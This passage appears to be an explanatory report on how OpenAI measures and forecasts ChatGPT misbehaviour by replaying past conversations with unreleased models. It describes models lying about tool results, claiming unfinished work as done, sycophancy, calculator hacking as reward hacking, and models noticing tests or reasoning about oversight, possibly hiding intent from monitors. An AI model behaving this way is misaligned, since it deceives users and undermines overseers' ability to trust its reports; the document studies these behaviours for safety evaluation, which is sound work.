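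Different definitions of a failed response could also contribute. According to the addendum, the tests check that a response contains no disallowed content, whereas the field estimates count every response that does not fully comply with the desired behaviour. A reply to someone with delusions might contain no disallowed content but fail to steer them towards help. But OpenAI's announcement also describes the test scores as compliance with desired behaviour, so it is unclear which standard the graders applied.

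The close match for self-harm is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI attributes the 65% fall to the improved model together with other safeguards introduced over the same period. The model alone may have produced a smaller fall. The addendum also reports two narrower self-harm tests, on which failures fell by 47% and 44%.

In a third set of figures, from clinicians' ratings of hard conversations, the October model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on self-harm and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These can't be compared with the field estimates, because the baseline is GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses, so even expert labels may contain considerable error.

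### Relative changes without absolute rates

None of the pairs shows how often the behaviour occurred. OpenAI published only the percentage change, and a 69% fall could take sycophancy from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.03%. The 14.5% figure from its laboratory test doesn't show how common sycophancy was in deployment either, because OpenAI chose prompts that could provoke flattery.

Measured rates of sycophancy vary widely with the choice of conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Anthropic studied ordinary conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them, according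 to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. The two studies also differ in their users and models, and the first counts messages while the second counts conversations.

OpenAI published some absolute figures in October 2025, but they describe users. It estimated that 0.03% of messages, or 30 per 100,000, indicated potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Multiplying this by the 2.4% failure rate on the emotional reliance test would give about 0.7 bad responses per 100,000 messages. That might seem a cautious upper estimate, since the test consists of hard cases.

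Williams and colleagues measured the rate directly for a later model, GPT-5.4. None of their 20 categories is called sycophancy, but one covers responses that encourage emotional reliance. Such responses occurred 32.1 times per 100,000 turns, about 45 times the rate the multiplication gave. The two figures come from different models and possibly different graders. The multiplication also counts only cases where the user already shows signs of attachment, although a chatbot can encourage dependence in anyone.

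## How can past conversations be replayed to forecast a new model's behaviour?

To estimate a field rate from a test, as with emotional reliance, researchers must guess how often users create the situations in the test. Deployment simulation avoids this guess by using the unreleased model to replay real conversations. Williams and colleagues adapt the idea from online advertising research on what would have happened if a different system had served the same users.

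OpenAI piloted the method before a release in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It repeated the exercise a month later, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the pipeline "still experimental". Many of the examples of misbehaviour in the GPT-5.6 system card came from replayed conversations, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

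### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose that in January 2026 a user asked GPT-5.2 to help plan a train journey, and that their third message asked for the cheapest fare on Friday. OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4, which it has not yet released, will behave. The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. If it draws the message about fares, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest. The part it keeps is the *prefix*, here three user messages and GPT-5.2's first two replies.
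2. GPT-5.4 writes a reply to the prefix, in an environment built to resemble ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not seen before.
4. OpenAI adds any important new kinds to its list and freezes the grader's instructions for each category. The share of new replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, OpenAI samples GPT-5.4's own conversations, runs the same graders on them and audits them again for anything missing from the list.

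The grader's instructions should stay fixed because a change in the grader can look like a change in the model's behaviour. OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's results on Challenging Prompts because its graders had changed since the GPT-5 system card.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed the categories, the scoring rule and a two-week measurement window (12 to 26 March) in advance. After the release, they made the simulator more realistic, and they filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the paper's forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before release.

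OpenAI used the original forecasts mainly to look for alarming increases. It would have investigated further if the most safety-relevant categories had worsened more substantially, but it set no numerical threshold for this.

### Reading "5.4 → 5.2"

For each category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues define two rates:

r(X → Y) = share of replies flagged when model X answers prefixes from model Y's traffic

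r(X) = share of replies flagged when X answers its own users after release

The arrow points from the model that writes the reply to the model whose conversations supply the prefixes. "5.4 → 5.2" therefore means that GPT-5.4 is answering GPT-5.2's users. This is easy to misread, because the same paper also writes "GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4" when it means that one release followed the other. The rates for harassment show the notation in use:

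| Rate | Who wrote the replies | Whose conversations | Harassment per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(5.2) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2's | 56.0 |
| r(5.4 → 5.2) | GPT-5.4, in replay | GPT-5.2's | 36.5 |
| r(5.4) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's | 63.4 |

OpenAI can compute the first two rates before it releases GPT-5.4, and it uses the second to estimate the third. The estimate would be exact, apart from sampling noise, if GPT-5.4's users had the same mix of conversations as GPT-5.2's, and if GPT-5.4 behaved in the replay as it does in ChatGPT. Here the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 gives another rate, r(5.4 → 5.4), which helps to locate such errors because the users are the same as in r(5.4) and only the environment differs. OpenAI can compute this rate only after release.

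In the system card published at release, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. The revised simulator's forecast was 36.5. The measured rate was higher than both, so the revision made the harassment forecast worse. OpenAI had warned in the card that its forecasts covered the model alone, without the other safeguards around it, and that it expected lower rates in production.

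### What the graders look for

The eleven categories of disallowed content are harassment, hate, support for extremism, graphic violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, help with violent crime, help with non-violent crime, unsafe responses about self-harm, reinforcement of delusional or manic beliefs, and encouragement of emotional dependence. The nine categories of misaligned behaviour are less familiar:

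| Category | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have finished a task or answered a question when it has not |
| Claiming background work | Tells the user it is working in the background when it is not |
| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not |
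| Concealing uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete |
| Claiming real-world experiences | Claims first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts in the physical world |
| Confirmation hacking | Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched |
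| Evaluation awareness | States in its reasoning that it is being tested |

The last category affects whether the other rates can be trusted, though it isn't misconduct in itself. For all nine categories, the graders also read the model's chain of thought. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason in ways that are harder to follow, skip important steps or learn to hide their intent. The measured rates could then fall while the behaviour stayed just as common. The forecast would still look accurate, because the graders would miss the same cases before and after release.

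The two groups also differ in that the audit in this research looked only for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, not for new kinds of harmful content.

### Whose conversations are in the sample

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they reply, and all the users had settings that allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample leaves out:

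- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in the user's history
- conversations by OpenAI's own employees
- conversations with file attachments, which the pipeline could not process.

Some of these exclusions probably matter for the behaviours on the list. Someone who uploads a long contract and asks for a summary gives the model a chance to claim falsely that it read the whole document. A company that builds a customer service bot on the API writes its own instructions, which may provoke failures that ChatGPT's users never see. The direction of the bias is hard to guess. OpenAI applied the same filter to the replayed conversations and to those it measured after release, so even a perfect match between forecast and outcome would not show that the forecast held for the excluded uses. For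 Codex, OpenAI ran a separate study on its own staff's tasks, with simulated tools.

Removing personal information from the conversations can also distort the measured rates. When GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 in the replays, OpenAI suspected that the removal process was creating false positives and affecting the two models differently. A correct detail may look invented once the text it came from has been removed.

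The conversation prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecast date from 11 December to 31 January, so they were about five to twelve weeks old when the model came out. Williams and colleagues chose a long window, which averages out seasonal changes such as school holidays but misses recent shifts in what people ask. They later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

### One reply at a time

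Each replay produces a single reply, which no user answers. In the train journey example, GPT-5.4 takes over a conversation that GPT-5.2 began. If GPT-5.4 had been there from the start, it might have asked about dates in its first reply, and the user's next two messages would have been different. Williams and colleagues therefore call the method a single-turn approximation. It can't show how users adapt to a new model, for example by trusting it with harder tasks, or how the model's earlier replies influence its later ones.

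Replays also give only a rate per assistant turn, which OpenAI can't convert into a rate per conversation or per user. Sheahan searched real conversations for users whose mood worsened, but OpenAI can't do this with replays because they have no next message from the user.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That is more reassuring for behaviours that fit into one reply, such as inventing a search result, than for harms that build up over weeks. Partly because some problems may emerge only in long exchanges, OpenAI introduced separate tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user reacts to each reply and graders check every reply instead of only the last. But the simulated users are adversarial, so the results can't show how often these problems occur in deployment.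 For emotional reliance, the replays forecast 10.6 bad turns per 100,000 and OpenAI measured 32.1. Failing to capture gradual build-up would lead to an underestimate, but so could faults in the simulator.

A replay may also fail to reproduce the state of the outside world. If GPT-5.4 searches in March for Friday's fare, it won't find the pages that GPT-5.2 would have found in January. New features are even harder to test this way, because old conversations contain no requests to use tools that did not yet exist. Williams and colleagues caution that their results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in model capabilities.

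### How an audit would have caught calculator hacking

The habit missing from OpenAI's list for GPT-5.1 was calculator hacking. For example, a user might ask for the latest figures on rents in Leeds, and the model might use its browser tool to add two numbers, then reply as though it had looked the figures up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking because the model appears to search but doesn't.

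The audit can find such a behaviour without a grader for it. OpenAI used conversations from GPT-5 to simulate the deployment of GPT-5.1, and found that its audit would have found calculator hacking before users encountered it. The behaviour did not have to appear in the old conversations, as long as they contained ordinary requests that led GPT-5.1 to produce it. Random samples of real traffic contain plenty of those requests. OpenAI could then have written a grader for calculator hacking and forecast its rate like that of any other behaviour.

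This was a retrospective check on a behaviour OpenAI already knew about, and Williams and colleagues call it "limited positive evidence". One success is weak evidence of the audit's sensitivity, meaning the share of new misbehaviours it would catch. An audit that caught half of them would have a 50% chance of passing a test on a single misbehaviour.

Calculator hacking was also unusually easy to find because it was so common. OpenAI says its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the GPT-5 series forecasts. That would put it above the 322 per 100,000 turns measured for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4, so a replay of 200,000 turns would contain more than 640 cases. An audit with only a 1% chance of noticing each case, independently, would still have a 99.8% chance of noticing at least one of 640. With 10 cases, its chance would be about 10%.

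Williams and colleagues' audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. How reassuring this is depends on their assumption that the audit finds every new kind with at least 10 cases in the sample. Calculator hacking does not test that assumption, because it had hundreds of cases.

OpenAI has tried a more demanding test on a different system, the monitor that watches its staff's coding agents. It removed all or nearly all mention of a known category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, then checked how the monitor classified examples of that category. Of the cases normally rated level 3 for severity, 95% would still have received at least level 2, but fewer than half would have received level 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so more than half of these cases would have fallen below the usual threshold for human review.

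The same test could be run on replayed chats by withholding the nine misaligned behaviours one at a time and checking which ones the audit rediscovers. The rare ones would be the most informative because their counts would be much closer to the 10 cases at which the audit is supposed to be perfect. For example, at the rate of 8.3 per 100,000 turns measured for GPT-5.4, false claims of background work would appear about 17 times in a sample of 200,000 turns.

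## How close were the replay forecasts to the rates measured after release?

For a typical category of misbehaviour, OpenAI's replay forecasts for ChatGPT were off by a factor of about 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the only model whose rates the researchers forecast without knowing the outcome, assuming the same rates as GPT-5.2 would have been about as accurate.

### The forecasts and what they had to beat

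Williams and colleagues forecast rates in 20 categories for each of three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), giving 60 forecasts to compare with the rates measured after release. Each new model responded to messages from its predecessor's users, so GPT-5 supplied conversations but has no forecast. Of the roughly 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the other three models.

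Of the 60 pairs, the 20 for GPT-5.4 are stronger evidence because their forecasts were blind. The team worked out the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after both models were in use, so knowing the outcomes could have influenced its choices about the simulator, even unintentionally.

The paper compares the replays with two simpler methods. The *previous-rate baseline* assumes that each behaviour will be as common with the new model as with the old one. It needs no new measurements, since OpenAI has already measured the old model. The other method converts scores on Challenging Prompts into rates, using a formula fitted to earlier models. It is available only for nine categories of disallowed content.

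### Typical errors

OpenAI reported a median error factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Across the 60 pairs, forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the behaviours differ so much in frequency. In GPT-5.4's traffic, fabricated facts occurred 322 times per 100,000 turns and evaluation awareness about 2 times. Any method that gives the common behaviours high rates and the rare ones low rates will produce a strong correlation. Calculated from the GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues list, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline, and the median error factor is about 1.5 for both.

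The table shows 12 of the 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 turns. The GPT-5.2 rates include an adjustment that keeps zero counts usable, so some differ from the raw rates by 0.1.

| Category | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's rate | Error factor of forecast | Error factor of previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
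| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Emotional dependence | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Confirmation hacking | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
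| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Evaluation awareness | 2.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

The replays beat the baseline more often in categories where the rate changed substantially. In 11 of the 20 categories, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the replays came closer than the baseline in eight of them. They came closer in only three of the nine steadier categories. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in the simulator, which adds error to the replay forecast even when the rate barely changes and the old rate is almost exactly right.

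### Predicting rises and falls

The researchers predict whether a rate will rise or fall with the new model by comparing two replays, in which the old and new models each answer the old model's users. Any simulator bias that affects both replays equally cancels out.

Across the three releases, rates in the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the right direction in 12 and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score. The test therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the replays were right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. The replays' successes on extremism rest on very few cases. For GPT-5.4, they forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, or roughly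 one flagged reply with the old model and two with the new in a sample of about 200,000 replies.

For the 14 smaller changes, the replays predicted the direction correctly eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, while guessing would be right about seven times. Over all 27 changes, the replays were right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

The result of 12 out of 13 also depends on hindsight, since before release a developer can see only which changes the replays predict, not which rates will actually change by a factor of 1.5. For the published rates, the replays predicted 12 changes of at least that size. The direction was right in ten of these, and the real change was that large in seven. The more worrying of the two errors in direction was for help with violent crime, which the replays predicted would fall by more than half with GPT-5.2. The measured rate rose from 19.7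 to 24.9 per 100,000.

### How the formal test scored "lying about tools"

For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues replaced the error factor with a score called *binomial negative log-likelihood*. It treats every assistant turn as a toss of a weighted coin that comes up "misbehaves" with the forecast probability, and it measures how surprising the real tosses were under that forecast. With p as the forecast rate and r as the realised rate:

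penalty per turn = −[r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

A lower penalty is better, and on average a forecaster gets the lowest penalty by stating the true rate.

For "lying about tools", the replay forecast was 198.2 per 100,000 turns, the previous rate was 65.0 and the realised rate was 206.8. The two methods can be compared over 100,000 turns:

1. The replay forecast gave each of the 206.8 lies a probability about 3.05 times as high as the baseline did. The natural logarithm of 3.05 is about 1.115, so the replay's penalty is lower by 206.8 × 1.115, or about 230.6.
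2. It also gave each of the other 99,793.2 turns a slightly lower probability of being honest. That adds about 0.00133 per turn, or 133.1 in total.
3. The net difference is about 97.5 in the replay's favour.

Using unrounded rates, the paper gives the difference as −97.4 per 100,000 turns (−9.74 × 10⁻⁴ per turn). The minus sign means the replay did better.

The researchers averaged these differences over the 20 categories, and common behaviours dominate the average. A forecast of half the true rate receives a larger penalty than a perfect forecast, by about 0.19 times the true rate. This extra penalty is about 39 for a behaviour that occurs 200 times per 100,000 turns and about 0.4 for one that occurs twice, although both forecasts are wrong by a factor of two. For extremism, where both methods were badly wrong, the difference between them was only 1.4.

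Three categories made up about four-fifths of the differences across all 20, ignoring signs. Lying about tools favored the replays by 97.4, while fabricated facts and calculator hacking favored the previous-rate baseline by 99.6 and 57.0. The total across all categories favored the baseline by 64.6, so the study found no support for its main hypothesis that replays would beat the baseline.

If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The researchers therefore reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination and counted how often the average favoured the replays at least as strongly as the observed average did. This happened in 66% of combinations, giving a p-value of 0.66.

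Without the fabricated-facts category, the total would have favoured the replays by 35.0. That category's grader is also one of the weaker ones, with lower precision according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so more of its flags are false alarms. The replays' failure to beat the baseline isn't strong evidence that they are useless, because a single doubtful category can reverse the sign of the average. But the study didn't show an advantage over a method that takes no extra work.

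The researchers write that they care less about absolute errors than about large multiplicative ones, but they used the likelihood score because the error factor is hard to use in a statistical test. Scoring by error factor would not have supported the hypothesis either. The geometric mean error factor for GPT-5.4 is about 1.75 for the replays and 1.8 for the previous rates.

### Three sets of results from one preregistration

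Williams and colleagues preregistered the study by publicly filing their predictions and tests in advance. The first forecasts date from 6 March 2026, before the release, and the revised ones from 20 April. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected errors in their inputs. The table gives the results at each stage. Differences are averages per 100,000 turns, and a negative number means the replays did better.

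| Stage | Against the previous rate | p | Against Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed before release | +4.8 (better in 11 of 20) | 0.64 | −5.8 (better in 7 of 9) | 0.13 |
| Forecasts filed on 20 April | −7.8 (12 of 20) | 0.20 | −9.2 (8 of 9) | 0.006 |
| After corrections | +3.2 (11 of 20) | 0.66 | −6.1 (6 of 9) | 0.047 |

Both errors had made the replays look better than they were. One was a copying mistake in the previous-rate baseline. The researchers had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which put the baseline far below the rate of 322 per 100,000 later measured for GPT-5.4. Correcting this one number accounts for the whole shift from −7.8 to +3.2.

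The other error was in the code that converted Challenging Prompts scores into rates. Correcting it strengthened that baseline and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. The p-value comes from the 512 possible combinations of signs across the nine categories, 24 of which favoured the replays at least as much as the real result. Two more would have put it above the usual 0.05 threshold. Williams and colleagues say that this result should not count as confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

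Much of the replays' advantage in this comparison comes from two categories. GPT-5.4 gave no bad responses to the Challenging Prompts about non-violent crime, so the formula's forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, while the replays' forecast was 12.0 and the measured rate was 11.4. For sexual content, the formula's forecast was 53.9, the replays' was 92.1, and the measured rate was 110.2.

The first row of the table best shows how useful the method was at the time, because it covers the only forecasts OpenAI had when it decided to release GPT-5.4. Those forecasts were slightly less accurate than the previous rates, and their lead over Challenging Prompts could easily be due to chance. The first row may still overstate their accuracy, because only the last row includes the corrections. The later improvement in the simulator seems real, but it came too late to inform that release.

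### The missed rise in calculator hacking

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic in the browser and presents it as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the measured rate would have produced about 70 flagged replies in 200,000, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

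The habit occurred 11 times per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and then tripled, whereas the forecast was that it would almost disappear. The previous-rate baseline was also wrong, but only by a factor of 3.2. Without this category, the replays' average error factor would fall from 1.75 to about 1.5, while the baseline's would stay at about 1.75.

Williams and colleagues suspect that their largest errors arose mainly because the replays ran through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is plausible for tool misuse, because a model can't misuse the browser in the usual way if the simulated browser is missing or behaves oddly. But the forecast for lying about tools was almost exactly right, so the simulator did not fail on everything that involves tools. The researchers would have had trouble telling in advance which of these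 two forecasts to trust.

Replays with GPT-5.1 would have exposed the behaviour before release. Two releases later, replays could still produce it, but their estimate of how often it occurred was almost useless.

### Errors from the simulator and errors from changing conversations

By replaying GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, Williams and colleagues could separate the simulator's errors from those caused by changing conversations. The ratio of forecast to outcome splits into two parts:

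r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

The bracket with two replays shows the effect of changing conversations, because both replays use the same model and simulator but different users' conversations. The bracket with r(5.4) shows the effect of the simulator, because it compares a replay with real use by the same population.

The two effects can cancel. If the older conversations halved the forecast rate and the simulator doubled it, the forecast would be perfect even though each part was wrong by a factor of two. A small total error is therefore weak evidence that either part is accurate.

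The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can make a simulator more faithful but can't easily foresee how users will change. But this breakdown of the errors comes from one step between two similar models, and it may not hold when the models differ more.

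A developer can also correct a forecast for simulator bias it has already measured. When GPT-5.2 replayed its own users' conversations, it produced 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns, compared with 56.0 in real use. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54.4. The measured rate was 63.4, so the error factor falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Across all nine categories with published figures, this correction lowers the median error factor from about 1.5 to 1.25. It improves the forecasts for harassment, hate, self-harm and graphic violence but worsens those for sexual content and non-violent crime.

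### Rates that move while the model stays the same

The rate measured after release also changes over time. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within the life of each model, leaving out weeks with unusually few conversations. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. In the categories with the largest variation, it varied more between successive models.

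Some of this movement reflects changes in what people ask, and some reflects OpenAI's updates to the system prompt and other settings while a model is in service. Chance probably contributes a good deal too. About 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations over seven weeks is fewer than 30,000 a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week. Counts that small can double or halve even when the underlying rate stays the same.

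GPT-5.4's measured rates come from a single fortnight, which began a week after release. Rates vary somewhat from week to week, so a different fortnight would have made some forecasts look better and others worse. An error factor of 1.2 or 1.3 may therefore be about as good as any method could achieve for the rarer categories. The researchers also came to favour more recent conversations because of this variation.

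### Checks on later models

OpenAI has continued to publish ChatGPT forecasts, but GPT-5.4 appears to be the only model for which it has published both a blind forecast and the measured outcome.

In April 2026, OpenAI forecast that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would violate its harassment policy before other safeguards acted. The GPT-5.6 card, published in July, did not check this forecast against production rates. OpenAI said a fair check was infeasible because it had changed its simulation pipeline so much that GPT-5.5's production rates were no longer comparable with the April estimates. It promised to prioritise such checks in future cards.

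The July card forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5. But the same card predicts no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably comes from a change in how OpenAI measures harassment, although the underlying conversations had changed too.

OpenAI did publish a test of the simulator alone. It replayed GPT-5.5 on conversations from GPT-5.5's own users and compared the results with real use. For disallowed content, the median error factor was 1.2, and most errors were small enough to be noise. For misaligned behaviour, the median was 1.5, and several errors were too large to be chance. These results suggest that the simulator was better than the one used for GPT-5.4, but the test leaves out the effect of changes in users' conversations. It is also not a forecast, because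 GPT-5.5 had already been released.

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. It flagged two changes as statistically significant, a rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and a fall in bad mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a lenient threshold (p below 0.1) and didn't correct for the number of categories tested, so about one in ten unchanged categories could look significant by chance. Among misaligned behaviours, it forecast about 30% fewer misrepresentations of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. The replays contained no calculator hacking, but the earlier simulator badly underestimated that behaviour, so the zero needs checking against GPT-5.6's real traffic.

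Later cards give little evidence on how close the forecasts were. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions introduced in ChatGPT that August, relies on Challenging Prompts and similar tests. In one of those tests, a simulated user discusses self-harm, and 90.1% of replies were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the previous default model. OpenAI saw no corresponding increase in bad responses in experiments with real users and said it would investigate the difference. The alignment section of the September card for GPT-6 Astra reports replay forecasts only for coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff.

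## Does a model's awareness of being tested distort the measured rate?

Awareness distorts a laboratory rate only if the model suspects a test more often in the laboratory than in real use, and also behaves differently when it does. For a given kind of situation, the distortion is

laboratory rate − field rate = (A_test − A_field) × (M_aware − M_unaware)

Here A_test and A_field are the shares of test runs and of real conversations in which the model thinks it is being tested. M_aware and M_unaware are how often it misbehaves when it does and doesn't think so. If either bracket is zero, awareness doesn't distort the measured rate. The formula assumes that the test and real use present the same situations, so any distortion from awareness is in addition to the effect of choosing hard cases for the test.

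### Three measures of awareness

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. For detection, they gave a finished transcript to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or a test. For stated awareness, a monitor (another copy of the model) read the model's chain of thought and looked for explicit reasoning that it was in an alignment test. A separate monitor looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how the model will be scored, rewarded or watched.

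Metagaming is broader than awareness of a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) takes the word from tabletop games, where a player may use knowledge that their character couldn't have. A model can metagame without believing it is in a test, and it can be wrong about how the scoring works. In one example, a training version of OpenAI's o3 had instructions not to use code for intermediate steps. It reasoned that somebody would see if it did, and decided to comply.

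| Source of transcripts | Called a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests (covert deception or sabotage) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics exam) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
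| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector recognised almost every traditional test. Its reasoning suggests it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

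The 26.8% for scheming tests is pooled from 15 tests, and nearly all of it comes from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. In 43.68% of about 6,000 runs of that test, GPT-5.2 stated that it was being tested. It did so in about 2% of runs across the other 14 tests combined, and in eight of those it never did.

The replays came close to real use on detection and showed somewhat less of the other two signals. About 21 of 300,000 replayed replies (0.007%) contained stated awareness, compared with about 54 of a similar number of real ones. GPT-5.2 was replaying its own users' conversations, which is easier than a real forecast, but the forecast of GPT-5.4's stated awareness was also close to the measured rate.

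The monitors make mistakes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had people check flagged replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic and confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of turns. That is a quarter of the 0.12% in the table, though the two figures may come from different models.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

On the AIME questions, the detector was right 99.93% of the time, but GPT-5.2 hardly ever reasoned about scoring while it solved them. The detector answered a direct question about a finished transcript, whereas the model that wrote the transcript may never have considered whether it was being tested. Even if it had, it would still have needed to solve the problems.

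Williams and colleagues had monitors read a model's reasoning and actions, then score how much awareness of being tested influenced its decisions. On a scale from 0 to 4, stated awareness averaged 1.14 in scheming tests and 0.00062 in real use. On a scale from 0 to 100, metagaming averaged 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use.

These averages reflect both how often the reasoning occurs and how much it matters when it does. Dividing each metagaming average by the share of flagged runs gives a rough score per flagged run, assuming the other runs scored about zero. That score is about 96 in reward-hacking tests, 82 in scheming tests, 67 in real use and 33 on SWE-Bench. So the large gap between alignment tests and real use comes mostly from how often the reasoning occurs. On the rare occasions when GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in real use, the monitor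 rated that reasoning as quite important.

The monitor infers influence from the written reasoning and can't observe what the model would have done otherwise. A high score also doesn't show whether the model behaved much better or much worse.

Researchers can check whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour by altering the model's internal activity and rerunning the test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more and said less often that it was being tested. Hobbhahn says some questions about causality remain.

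Other experiments found weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently.

A model's internal representations can also differ from what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested six models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe distinguished tests from ordinary chats better than chance in every model, but its score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test (the correlation stayed below 0.19). Probes may also be detecting the format of a prompt rather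 than awareness of a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that they respond overwhelmingly to the structured layout of benchmarks and fail to generalise to free-form prompts.

### Which way the bias runs

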